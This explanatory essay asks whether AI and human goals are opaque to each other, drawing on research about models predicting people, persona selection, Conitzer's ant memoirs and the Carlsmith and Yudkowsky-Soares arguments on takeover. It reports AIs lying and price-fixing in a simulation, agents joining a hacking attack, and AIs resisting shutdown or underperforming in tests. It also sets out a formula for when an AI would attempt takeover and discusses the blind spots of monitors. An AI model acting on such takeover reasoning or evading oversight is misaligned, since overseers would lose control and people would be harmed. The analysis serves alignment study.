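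An AI could do some of these without the others. A program that reads number plates could predict the widower's Sunday drive without any notion of grief. An AI might also know exactly what people want and still predict them badly, because it misjudges how they make decisions. Human goals are opaque to an AI that can't identify or state them, and arbitrary to one that can state them but isn't moved by them.

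### Understanding a stubbed toe without a toe

People can use their own brains as a model of other people's. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI lacks this shortcut, which is a reason to think it would find people hard to understand. A person can guess how someone with a stubbed toe feels by imagining stubbing her own. An AI can't do this, or find out what people will laugh at by checking whether it is amused. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that an AI has to build a model of something unlike itself from scratch, by learning.

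This makes the task harder at first, but it doesn't limit how well an AI could eventually do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the AI to a robot arm. Someone who had seen only living arms might expect a robot arm to need blood, but it works well without any. An AI could likewise learn to predict who will wince, and when, without wincing itself.

The shortcut of imagining oneself in another person's place can also mislead. A host who loves parties may not notice that a guest wants to go home. An AI that had learned about people from evidence wouldn't make that particular mistake. Its lack of the shortcut is therefore a better reason to doubt that human goals would move it than to doubt that it could predict them.

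### Taking people to be too rational

Experiments have found that language models systematically overestimate how rational people are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to predict which of two gambles people would choose. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. A 50 per cent chance of $100 has an expected value of $50, so someone who cared only about expected value would choose it over a certain $40, but many people would take the $40.

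The researchers used 9,831 such problems, each of which at least 15 people had already answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice of higher expected value, where 1 is a perfect match. People chose that option less consistently, with a correlation of only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with what people did, so they were informative but far from accurate. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what the humans had chosen.

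In a second experiment, the models had to infer preferences from choices. They compared 47 choices and judged how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Choosing that sweet over two others, for example, suggests a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else was offered. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking from an earlier study, and at 0.87 when the items were electric shocks.

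Like the models, people interpret one another's choices as if the chooser were rational. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the gambles, so it is unknown whether human observers would have done better than GPT-4o. The researchers cite an older study in which people underestimated how much risk affected others. The mistake could still lead an AI to underestimate the strength of the tea drinker's preference.

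Much of the later work looks at what models choose for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains unless their instructions suggest otherwise. In experiments by Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs, where people tend to make mistakes.

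Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models a choice between cheaper and better versions of products such as jam. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as routine. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the better product when it was a treat, much as a person might be. The researchers were testing a theory that people choose this way because a treat makes them focus more on quality and less on price. They varied the prices and qualities slightly to see whether ten of the models did the same. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both changes.

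The models may therefore reach humanlike choices through a different process. However, Sun and colleagues took the human pattern from theory and earlier experiments and did not ask people the same questions. A model that chooses differently from a person might also be able to predict accurately what a person would choose.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction more directly, by measuring how much probability various models gave to each response in transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants. Among base models, which have learned only to predict text, newer ones did better than older ones. Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a useful assistant, made the predictions worse in almost every comparison.

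The effect was small but growing. In the Qwen family of models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, on a scale where researchers usually call 0.2 small. Binz and colleagues suggest that some post-training teaches models to give correct answers where people often give incorrect ones. If so, the assistants' errors come partly from what companies train them to do, and don't show that a network can't learn how people behave.

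Facts about a participant, such as age, nationality and any clinical diagnosis, hardly improved the predictions. A model may contain a great deal of information about people in general and still fail to predict what a particular person will do.

### What a model can learn from human writing

To continue a story, a language model has to keep track of what the characters want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. In the model's ending, David gives her a lukewarm reference. Writing this ending sensibly requires some idea of ambition and divided loyalty, or at least of how they affect people.

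The same training gives the model words for human goals. It has read many accounts of why people visit graves, so it can state the widower's goal as easily as he can, and perhaps more clearly. But some goals may depend on experiences that writing conveys badly, such as the pull of a smell from childhood. A model could repeat what people say about the smell and still miss something that matters to them, and its fluent answers would not show whether it had. An AI trained only on measurements from factories would have far more trouble understanding human goals, because it would have no human vocabulary.

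Further training can improve a model's predictions of people considerably. Binz, Akata and colleagues describe a model called Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They converted 160 psychological experiments, with more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants, into plain text. They then trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices, leaving its original weights unchanged and adding new ones amounting to 0.15 per cent of the total.

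The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each prediction by

−log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to what the participant actually did, so a lower score is better. Centaur's average was 0.44, Llama's was 0.58, and that of specialised models built by psychologists was 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 per cent. Llama had therefore come close to the specialised models without any special training on the experiments.

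Centaur also did well on experiments that differed from those in its training. After training on a task in which people travel by spaceship to look for treasure, it could predict people's choices when the story was about magic carpets instead. It did better than Llama at predicting answers to logic problems, although its training included no logical reasoning. In a study of economic games, it predicted human players correctly 64 per cent of the time but an artificial player only 35 per cent of the time. The people in the original study had also found the humans easier to predict.

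Critics doubt that Centaur understands the tasks. According to Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Illusion*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the questions with an instruction to choose option A, but Centaur kept giving the answers that fitted the original questions. This is a serious objection to treating Centaur as an observer of human goals, because an observer who predicted people's behaviour from their goals would notice that the task had changed. Simple memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Centaur also succeeded with new experiments, but it may have relied on clues that many experiments share.

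*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur has not faced severe enough tests and that predicting behavior well is not the same as explaining it. It also objects that nothing in Centaur imposes the basic limits of a human mind. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times very different from a person's. These are good reasons not to call Centaur a theory of the mind, but an AI doesn't need to work like a person to predict what people will do.

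A more relevant limitation of Centaur's results is that many psychological experiments give participants a goal, such as finding treasure. Centaur then predicts how people pursue that goal, which is easier than discovering what they want from life.

### Passing an ethics exam without caring

An AI that could predict and state human goals perfectly might still not be moved by them. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that a sufficiently clever cube maximizer could ace a written exam on ethics. If asked which of two actions would do more good, it would answer correctly, because a high mark would make people trust it with a factory. When it had to act, it would choose the action that led to more cubes. It could write a sensitive essay on the widower's devotion and then dig up the cemetery to make cubes from the titanium in people's artificial hips.

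Something similar happens among people. A fraudster may understand a lonely man's hopes better than the man's friends do, and use that understanding to rob him. But the fraudster presumably still cares about some ordinary human things, such as comfort or status, while the cube maximizer would care about none of them for their own sake.

Some people would say that anyone who sees no reason to be kind hasn't fully understood kindness. If they are right, the cube maximizer wouldn't fully understand it either. But it could still tell which actions were kind, explain why people admired them and predict who would perform them. Human goals would then be partly opaque to it, but not in a way that protected people from it.

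An exam can't show whether an AI cares, because a caring AI and an indifferent one could give the same answers. We would learn more from what they did when being kind meant giving something up. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximize a business's profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Claude could probably have explained what was wrong with this, but it might have been indifferent to honesty, cared about honesty but given more weight to its instructions, or treated the simulation as a game.

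### A human-like character

The cube maximizer is indifferent to human goals because its own goal is alien. A model trained on human writing might have more familiar goals. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defend a version of this idea, the persona selection model. In their view, a network that learns to predict text also learns to imitate the people and fictional characters who appear in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which answers users' questions. If this is right, people can often predict what the Assistant will do by asking what sort of person would behave as it does.

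The best evidence comes from the odd ways training on one task affects behaviour on others. When researchers trained a model to add unrequested security flaws to code, it also began to express a wish to harm people. The two behaviours have little in common technically, but a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, writing much the same code no longer suggested a bad character, and the model did not become malicious in general.

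Researchers have also found that models learn character traits early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that patterns of activity corresponding to such traits appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of OLMo-3's pre-training. Researchers could still use these patterns to change the model's behaviour after post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that the emotional content of a text is as detectable in the activity of base models as in that of finished assistants.

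Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning, a remark about not revealing its secret goal. Claude completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal. The model had probably read about paperclip maximisers and picked a typical secret for an AI to have. Philosophers invented the goal as an example of something no human would want, and it is now common in human writing about AI.

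An AI built from human sources won't necessarily be human-like as a whole. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that the Assistant could be a patchwork of many speakers, with values that nobody intended. It might combine a nurse's patience with a gambler's attitude to risk and a lawyer's idea of honesty. People could describe each trait but might be surprised by what the combination led the Assistant to do.

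### Is there something behind the character?

On a rival view, the human-like Assistant is a mask. The underlying network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them. People who hold this view often picture the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster wearing a smiling face. Its goals could be inscrutable, and it might drop the mask in an unfamiliar situation. The view at the opposite extreme is that the network is like a computer's operating system. It runs the Assistant but has no goals itself, so any goals belong to the Assistant.

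Marks and colleagues also describe a position between these, in which a network might learn to switch between characters to serve a goal none of them has. Suppose it can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer most questions as Alice and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. The system would then conceal what it knows without either character lying, and someone who examined only the characters' motives would miss this. But the goal behind the switching would probably be simple, and people could guess it from the training.

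The evidence so far doesn't settle which view is right. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting. It treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. This looks like text prediction, and they count it against the stronger versions of the shoggoth view. But an agent that wanted to stay hidden would have no reason to reveal itself in this test.

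In another test, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which the user flips a coin to choose Claude's next task. Heads meant a probability problem, which Claude likes, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. Although Claude was completing the user's words rather than writing its own reply, it continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it generally chose its preferred outcome more often, while its base model was usually close to even. So post-training had done more than teach the network how the Assistant talks. The network might have acquired the Assistant's preferences as its own, or the Assistant's traits might have spread to everything the network writes.

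A preference that the Assistant doesn't have would be stronger evidence. Researchers could ask a model to write as a pirate, a judge and a gardener in unrelated stories, and check whether all three steered events towards an outcome that none of them had reason to want. They could also suppress the patterns that correspond to the Assistant's traits. If the model still pursued the same outcome by new methods, the goal would probably not be the Assistant's. If the model stopped pursuing it, this would favour the persona selection model, though the suppression might only have damaged the model's ability to plan.

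Finding nothing would be weaker evidence. Marks and colleagues point out that the patterns post-training borrows from human characters may be easier to interpret than any it creates from scratch, so researchers may mostly find the human-like ones.

The answer could also change as companies do more post-training. AlphaZero never studied human games, so whatever goals it has can't come from human characters. Marks and colleagues think a language model might move in the same direction if developers trained it for long enough on very unfamiliar work, such as running hundreds of factories directly from their sensors. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and they had not noticed their explanatory model becoming less useful, but this is their impression, not a measurement.

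### The two directions compared

Neither view supports the claim that humans and AIs would each find the other's goals opaque. If the persona selection model is right, an AI's goals come largely from human material, and each side could learn to describe the other's. If an alien agent is behind the Assistant, it has still learned from human writing, while people have nothing comparable written by it, so human goals would be much clearer to it than its goals would be to us. It is more plausible that each side would find the other's goals arbitrary, since an AI with alien final goals could understand human goals thoroughly and see no reason to share them.

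| | People looking at an AI's goals | An AI looking at human goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden** | Shown: auditors without access to the network missed a planted goal | Plausible for one person's private aims, but unlikely for common human aims if the AI has learned from human writing |
| **Inexpressible** | Unknown: nobody has confirmed a case | Plausibly rare for an AI trained on human writing; unknown for one trained without it |
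| **Arbitrary** | Plausible: such goals seem possible, but nobody has shown that a current AI has one as a settled final goal | Plausible for an AI with alien final goals; unknown for current models |

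## Whether opacity is an alignment problem of its own

An advanced AI may understand human goals much better than people understand the AI's. This gap could be a danger in itself, or it could matter only because it hides dangers researchers have already named. One way to tell is to compare two cases in which the AI would do the same thing in every situation, but its overseers understand its goal in only one. Any difference between the cases is an effect of the opacity.

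### The same behaviour, understood or not

The AI at the chemical plant fills its tanks with mixtures that nobody can characterise. Suppose a chemist finally works out what they have in common. The AI carries on as before, and the mixtures are as poisonous or as harmless as they ever were. Only the overseers' position changes:

| | Overseers understand the goal | Overseers don't understand the goal |
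|---|---|---|
| **Harmful mixtures** | They know which materials to keep from the AI and can foresee what it would do in another factory | They can stop the poisoning they have noticed but can't tell where it will start next |
| **Harmless mixtures** | They can safely give the AI more plants to run | They must either take an unknown risk or give up a useful machine |

If nobody intervenes, the same number of fish die whether or not the overseers understand the AI's goal. Understanding it lets them intervene sooner and in the right place, unless the AI has become too powerful to stop.

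Opacity is costly even when the AI is harmless. Suppose the owners are considering putting the AI in charge of a second factory, and they think there is a 5 per cent chance that it is harmful. A harmless AI would earn them $10 million there, and a harmful one would do $1,000 million of damage. Going ahead would lose them 0.05 × 1,000 − 0.95 × 10, or $40.5 million on average, so they refuse. If understanding the AI's goal told them which kind they had, they would go ahead only with a harmless one and gain 0.95 × 10, or $9.5 million on average. The opacity therefore costs them $9.5 million on average, even though the AI is probably harmless.

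Whether the goal looks arbitrary matters less. If overseers knew that an AI wanted titanium cubes, their only trouble might be guessing how it would treat a borderline case, such as a cube with rounded corners.

### How much the known problems cover

This suggests that opacity makes other problems worse rather than being a separate problem. An opaque goal does damage if the AI wants something its overseers would reject, or if they misjudge an AI whose goal they would accept. Alignment researchers already study both problems.

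Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that rewards what the designers want. If raters give high scores to flattery, the objective is wrong, and an AI that learns it perfectly will flatter people. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained network to pursue that objective and not something else that earned the same reward. The CoinRun agent failed at this because it was rewarded for getting the coin but learned to run right. These two problems cover most of the ways training could produce a goal that overseers would reject, including one they could never describe. But overseers who understand both problems may still not know whether a particular AI has such a goal.

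Scalable oversight is the attempt to let people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. For example, one AI might write a long program while another looks for faults in it, so a person has to check only the faults the second AI points out. This would help with plans that are too complicated to follow, but the person must still be able to recognise a fault when the AI shows it to her.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate a further problem with an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might represent the theft internally while the people watching the video see nothing wrong. The researchers want to train a second system, the reporter, to read the AI's internal activity and answer "Is the diamond still there?"

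Overseers can train the reporter, which answers questions about what the AI knows, only on cases where people know the answer. An honest reporter would do well in these cases, but so would one that worked out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers would differ only when the video fooled people, which is when overseers most need the truth. Solving this problem would also help with hidden goals, because overseers could ask what the AI expected its plan to achieve.

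If researchers solved all these problems, a hidden goal would no longer be much of a threat, and an inexpressible goal might not be either. Overseers could ask whether a plan would kill anyone or take away their control, and reject it if the answer was yes, without knowing the plan's ultimate purpose. This is a good case for treating opacity as a form of known problems, but it assumes that people can describe every consequence they would care about.

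### Ants with human servants

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer challenges that assumption in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He worries that a superintelligence would have options no human could have dreamed of, so human concepts would give it little guidance in choosing among them. He sets aside the more usual worry that it would disobey. Because nobody can give an example of such an option, he imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, as ants conceive of them, and writes short memoirs by the humans who serve the ants.

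In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colonies and kill anteaters with spears. When ants begin to die of a disease, the humans don't know what to do. The ants have no concept of infection, so they never meant their human servants to study it. The colonies collapse, and the humans calmly continue with their tasks, having done everything the ants wanted of them.

The humans in the second memoir have more freedom, and killing anteaters gives them deep satisfaction. They therefore breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, release them beside the ant colonies, and spear them, sometimes after the anteaters have eaten many ants. Safety researchers often discuss rewards that misfire, but people could have foreseen most of their usual examples, such as an AI turning everything into paperclips. Conitzer stresses that the ants could neither have foreseen the farms nor understood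 them afterwards.

A stricter rule prevents the farms. In the fifth memoir, the humans may study whatever they like but may take only actions that ants can recognise. They discover that a fungus is killing the ants, and they turn infected ants away from the colony. An antifungal drug might have cured the disease, but the humans aren't allowed to develop one because no ant could understand what they were doing, and many colonies die.

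The humans in the seventh memoir try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. A council decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Its members disagree about this and have since moved on to what ants would want in situations involving quantum physics. Conitzer doubts that such questions have answers, because ants that could understand these options would no longer be ants as we know them. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what is good for ants.

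The ants could forbid whatever they don't understand and lose most of what their human servants could do for them, or permit it and lose control over what happens. This problem doesn't depend on the humans having an opaque goal. Even if the ants were certain that the humans wanted only to serve them, they would still have no opinion about antifungal drugs or the speed of light.

This part of the problem seems distinct from the known ones, even from outer alignment, which also covers failures to specify what the designers want. In outer alignment, the designers want something, and the objective can match or miss it. If the seventh memoir is right, the ants want nothing in particular about the most important decisions, so an objective has nothing to match.

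How much it applies to people depends on whether we are like ants. Unlike ants, we can ask for an explanation. Conitzer considers whether people could, with enough help and effort, learn to contribute usefully to any decision a superintelligence faced. He sees no reason to be confident that they could, and mentions that physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. But people often make good decisions about things they only partly understand. Engineers use quantum physics to design lasers, and a government can sensibly decide whether to pay for one.

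They can also judge some options by their results. A patient who knows no pharmacology can still choose to take the drug and live. If the ants could have told the humans to keep the colonies alive by any means, the humans would have made the antifungal. But such a broad instruction permits much more than that. In the sixth memoir, the humans must leave the ant hill unchanged but may do whatever they like elsewhere to protect it. They fill Mars and then other planets with laboratories for keeping the ants on Earth safe, and the ants never learn that other planets exist.

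Conitzer suggests that many alignment researchers implicitly have a more modest kind of AI in mind, one that might be far better than people at engineering, for example, but not generally beyond their understanding. He thinks current methods may be valuable for such systems. For a true superintelligence, he expects people to need answers to some of the hardest questions in philosophy, such as whether moral realism is true. If it is, people might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to the AI, though the right thing might still turn out to be for humanity to die out gradually and make room for a society of lizards.

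Conitzer proposes that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete". The term comes from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and solving it would also solve every other problem in the class. Aligning a superintelligence really well might therefore require solving all of philosophy. When computer scientists learn that a problem is NP-complete, they usually stop looking for a fast method that always gives the right answer, but they still look for methods that work reasonably well. Conitzer hopes that people could find similarly imperfect solutions to alignment, perhaps with help from AIs that aren't yet superhuman, or over a long period of reflection if they can avoid a race.

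### Harm that fits no category

A milder version of the ants' problem could affect people who oversee much less capable AIs. Monitors look for things that people have already named, so Pierucci and colleagues ask whether those names cover everything that affects an AI's behavior. They call this a problem of "construct completeness".

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 harmful plans, and 200 of them fit none of a monitor's categories. If the monitor catches 99 per cent of the other 800 and none of the 200, it catches 792 plans, or about 79 per cent of the total. Only 8 of the 208 it misses fit its categories, so improving it from 99 to 99.9 per cent on plans of that kind would catch only about 7 more. Engineers who tested it only on those kinds of plans would measure a 99 per cent success rate and see no sign of the other 200.

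The 20 per cent is invented, and the real figure could be close to zero. Whatever an AI's ultimate goal, a harmful plan will often include a familiar step, such as stealing a password. Overseers can also look for damage instead of motives. A sensor in the river would detect poison from the chemical plant even if nobody knew why the AI had made the poison. This works when people can recognise a harm in time to prevent the worst of it, so the monitor's blind spot matters most when the overseers wouldn't recognise the result as harmful either.

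### From strange drives to catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares think strange goals would be fatal in a superintelligence even if people never faced the ants' problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), reconstructs the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* roughly as follows:

1. AIs that people build with anything like current methods will have a complicated tangle of strange drives, which happened to earn high rewards in training.
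2. What such an AI wants most is a world that humans would find almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind could take over the world and reshape it to get what it wants most.
4. So if people build superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will take over and create a world that is almost worthless to them.

One objection to the first premise is that an intelligent AI would notice its strange drives and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, another online supplement to their book. Like Bostrom, they expect an AI to judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has. It would want to correct bad predictions about biology, since good predictions help with almost any goal. But an AI that wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall would see that this desire leads to more giant cheesecakes, so it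 would have no reason to remove it.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect reflection to make an AI's goals even harder to predict. People usually value their curiosity, but an AI might regard its own as a crude substitute for calculating which facts are worth learning, and delete it once it could do the calculation. Small differences early on could also lead to very different results. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their whole outlook on life to a thought they had one day when they were about six, and who doubt they would have had it on another day.

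The second premise relies on an older idea of Yudkowsky's, the fragility of value. If an AI shared every human value except the dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever. More generally, two sets of values may agree in ordinary situations but disagree when someone pursues one of them to an extreme. Suppose people value x units of something at 10x − x², while an AI values it at 10x. Up to 5 units, both prefer more. But at 100 units, the value is 1,000 to the AI and −9,000 to the people. A more powerful AI can go further beyond the range in which they agree.

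In an earlier essay, Carlsmith points out that this reasoning also applies between humans. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who mainly want to prevent suffering. Yet with unlimited power, the first group might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer to leave it empty. If small differences in values are as dangerous as the argument implies, most people are like paperclip maximisers to each other. Carlsmith calls the reply that humans would agree after enough reflection a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

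In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith accepts the second premise for AIs that have their own aims for the long-term future and pursue them extremely hard, but he disputes the step from wanting a different world to taking over this one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many strange preferences would probably have at least one that can't be fully satisfied, so it could always do slightly better with more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI some reason to take over, but that it may have stronger reasons not to.

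He lists four things that affect the AI's choice: how much it wants the power, how content it is with the best it can get by obeying, how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how averse it is to the actions a takeover would require. One simple way to combine them is to say that a takeover is worth attempting for the AI only if

pA − (1 − p)F − I > 0

where p is its chance of success, A is how much it prefers the result of a successful takeover to the best result of obeying, F is the cost of failure, and I is its aversion to the actions themselves. Suppose A is 100, F is 50 and I is 20. If its chance of success is 10 per cent, the total is 10 − 45 − 20, or −55, so it obeys. At 99 per cent, the total is 99 − 0.5 − 20, or 78.5, and it attempts the takeover. But if I were 120, it would refuse even then.

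Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligence could take over so easily that almost any ambition would be enough reason to try. That assumption is more plausible for a superintelligence than for the less powerful AIs that Carlsmith mainly has in mind. The formula does not depend on whether humans could describe what the AI would do with its power. They would need to understand its motives only to estimate A, F and I.

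### Strange motives in an obedient AI

Carlsmith thinks the argument from strange drives is really about an AI that nobody can overrule, which Yudkowsky calls a sovereign. A sovereign would need almost perfect values, and even then it would take over the world before doing good things with it. He thinks people should aim for something closer to a corrigible AI, which follows instructions and accepts correction or shutdown even though its values are imperfect. He argues such an AI's motives could be much stranger than a sovereign's without causing disaster.

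He uses "human-like motives" to mean motives built from human concepts. By this definition, a machine that wanted paperclips, as people understand them, would have human-like motives. His question is therefore closer to whether an AI could be safe with a goal that can't be expressed in human concepts than to whether it could be safe with an arbitrary goal.

The motives he cares about most are directed at actions rather than results. An honest woman, for example, refuses to tell a lie now even if refusing means she will tell five later. An AI could similarly refuse to resist shutdown simply because of the kind of action resisting is. If its overseers had instructed it to work towards some distant result, it would stop when they told it to.

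Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in every training case but differs from it in some others. The AI might still reject every lie it would need to tell to take over. People also differ slightly in what they count as honest, and we don't usually conclude that they will be dangerously dishonest in an unusual situation. He also compares the AI to image-recognition systems, which can misclassify doctored pictures in ways no human would but are still reliable enough for many uses. He accepts that an AI capable of destroying the world would have to be far more reliable than one that sorts pictures of cats.

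A capable AI, however, doesn't just respond to the options people give it. When Carlsmith gave a talk on the essay in December 2025, an audience member objected that an AI that searches for plans is more likely to find the exceptional cases. Suppose schmonesty permits a harmful lie in one plan out of a million. An AI that considers ten plans will hardly ever find such a plan, but one that considers a billion will find about a thousand, and if lying is useful, some of them may look like the best plans available.

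Carlsmith agrees that this is a real problem. Researchers call a version of it the nearest unblocked neighbour. For example, an AI that is forbidden to lie may find a way to mislead people with true statements. Carlsmith hopes an AI could use its concept of honesty as a filter to rule out some plans, then choose among the rest for other reasons, rather than try to be as honest as possible. A filter wouldn't push the concept to its extremes, but the AI could still find the gaps in it. He doesn't think making the prohibitions absolute will help either, because an AI that gave infinite weight to never lying might become obsessed with the slightest chance that a remark was false.

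A reader of the Carlsmith essay doubted that current training would make an AI care deeply about such rules. The reader thought the AI would probably learn to pursue its task, regard an order to stop as an obstacle, and follow the rules only superficially. Carlsmith responds to this kind of worry that nobody has yet shown that slightly different rules would make an AI seek power. Writers have argued at length that human values are fragile, but he knows of no comparable argument that corrigibility is fragile.

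He concedes that strangeness makes the task harder. If people don't share the concepts behind an AI's motives, they will find it harder to predict how those motives apply in new situations and to rule out that the AI is only pretending to be aligned. He says it is extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that have strange drives and are cleverer than humans. His reply is strongest for AIs of intermediate ability, because people might still be able to limit what those AIs could do and check their work.

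As in the chemical plant example, strange motives can be harmless, but the overseers have less evidence that they are.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

Carlsmith observed in November 2025 that when AIs had deceived people, resisted shutdown or deliberately done badly in tests, they had mostly done so for reasons people could recognise. They were trying to be helpful or harmless, to finish a task, to play a character, or perhaps to gain power or survive for its own sake. In his talk a month later, he said no AI had yet concluded that it was an alien whose favourite world humans would find worthless, and that it should therefore take over. He added that this might change within six months.

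The Hugging Face attack and the MJ Rathbun case don't show that an AI had opaque goals. The agents in the attack mostly wanted to satisfy a test's scorer, and familiar motives explain what MJ Rathbun wrote. Pierucci and colleagues discuss other incidents, in which Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but mistakes in the set-up let them reach the systems of real organisations. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Making the truth clearer to it didn't reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic warned against inferring what Claude believed from its written reasoning alone, so its beliefs were hard to establish, but a wish to complete the task would explain the attacks. Pierucci and colleagues say the case isn't evidence of a xeno-representation.

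These incidents fit Carlsmith's reading but support it less than they seem to. Investigators can describe a motive only in terms they already have, so they might mistake a strange goal for the nearest familiar one. Suppose they would find a familiar explanation for every incident with an ordinary cause and for half of those with a strange cause. Finding a familiar explanation would then only double the odds that the cause was ordinary.

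The Hugging Face attack also counts against Carlsmith's hope that AIs will reject rogue actions. He thinks people could get a great deal of safe help from more advanced AIs that followed instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025, and that if a few went rogue, the rest could help deal with them. But about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack, and many recognised that it was outside their task. They were doing a hacking test, so they may have been readier to attack than an ordinary assistant would be. Still, they caused harm while pursuing a goal that anyone could understand.

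### What each remedy would fix

Giving AIs human-like motives would mainly make their goals easier to understand, and the AIs could still be dangerous. People resist being killed or brainwashed, and few of us would trust any human with unlimited power. A human-like character might also react badly to the monitoring and retraining that safety requires. In his talk, Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that AIs will be human-like anyway because they learn from human writing, in which case developers should focus on shaping that character well.

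Corrigibility is meant to limit the harm even if nobody understands the AI's goal. It needn't mean complete obedience. Carlsmith suggests that an AI could act like a conscientious objector, refusing to take part in something immoral but not trying to stop people from retraining it or shutting it down. Its weakness is that somebody has to give the instructions and notice when the AI needs correcting. The ants in the fifth memoir had perfectly obedient servants and died because they couldn't have approved the cure.

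Better tools for reading models would help the owners of the chemical plant, who lose money because they can't tell a harmless AI from a harmful one. The tools might not have to translate the AI's goal into words. If one of the internal structures that Pierucci and colleagues hope to find were active whenever the AI was about to make a poisonous mixture, the overseers could use it as a warning without knowing what it represented. But they would still need to know that the mixture was poisonous, and the warning wouldn't help much if they couldn't stop the AI.

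Yudkowsky and Soares recommend not building superintelligence with anything like current methods. Nobody would then have to read a superintelligence's goal or rely on its obedience, and nobody would face the ants' choice. But people would give up whatever benefits superintelligence might bring, and every developer capable of building it would have to comply. Such a ban also wouldn't cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were far from superintelligent.

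Carlsmith shares their alarm about superintelligences with strange motives. He hopes that corrigible AIs of intermediate ability could do enough alignment research to give people a better option before anyone builds such a superintelligence. Conitzer also has some hope that these AIs could help, but warns that they would probably understand as little as we do about how the world looks to a superintelligence.
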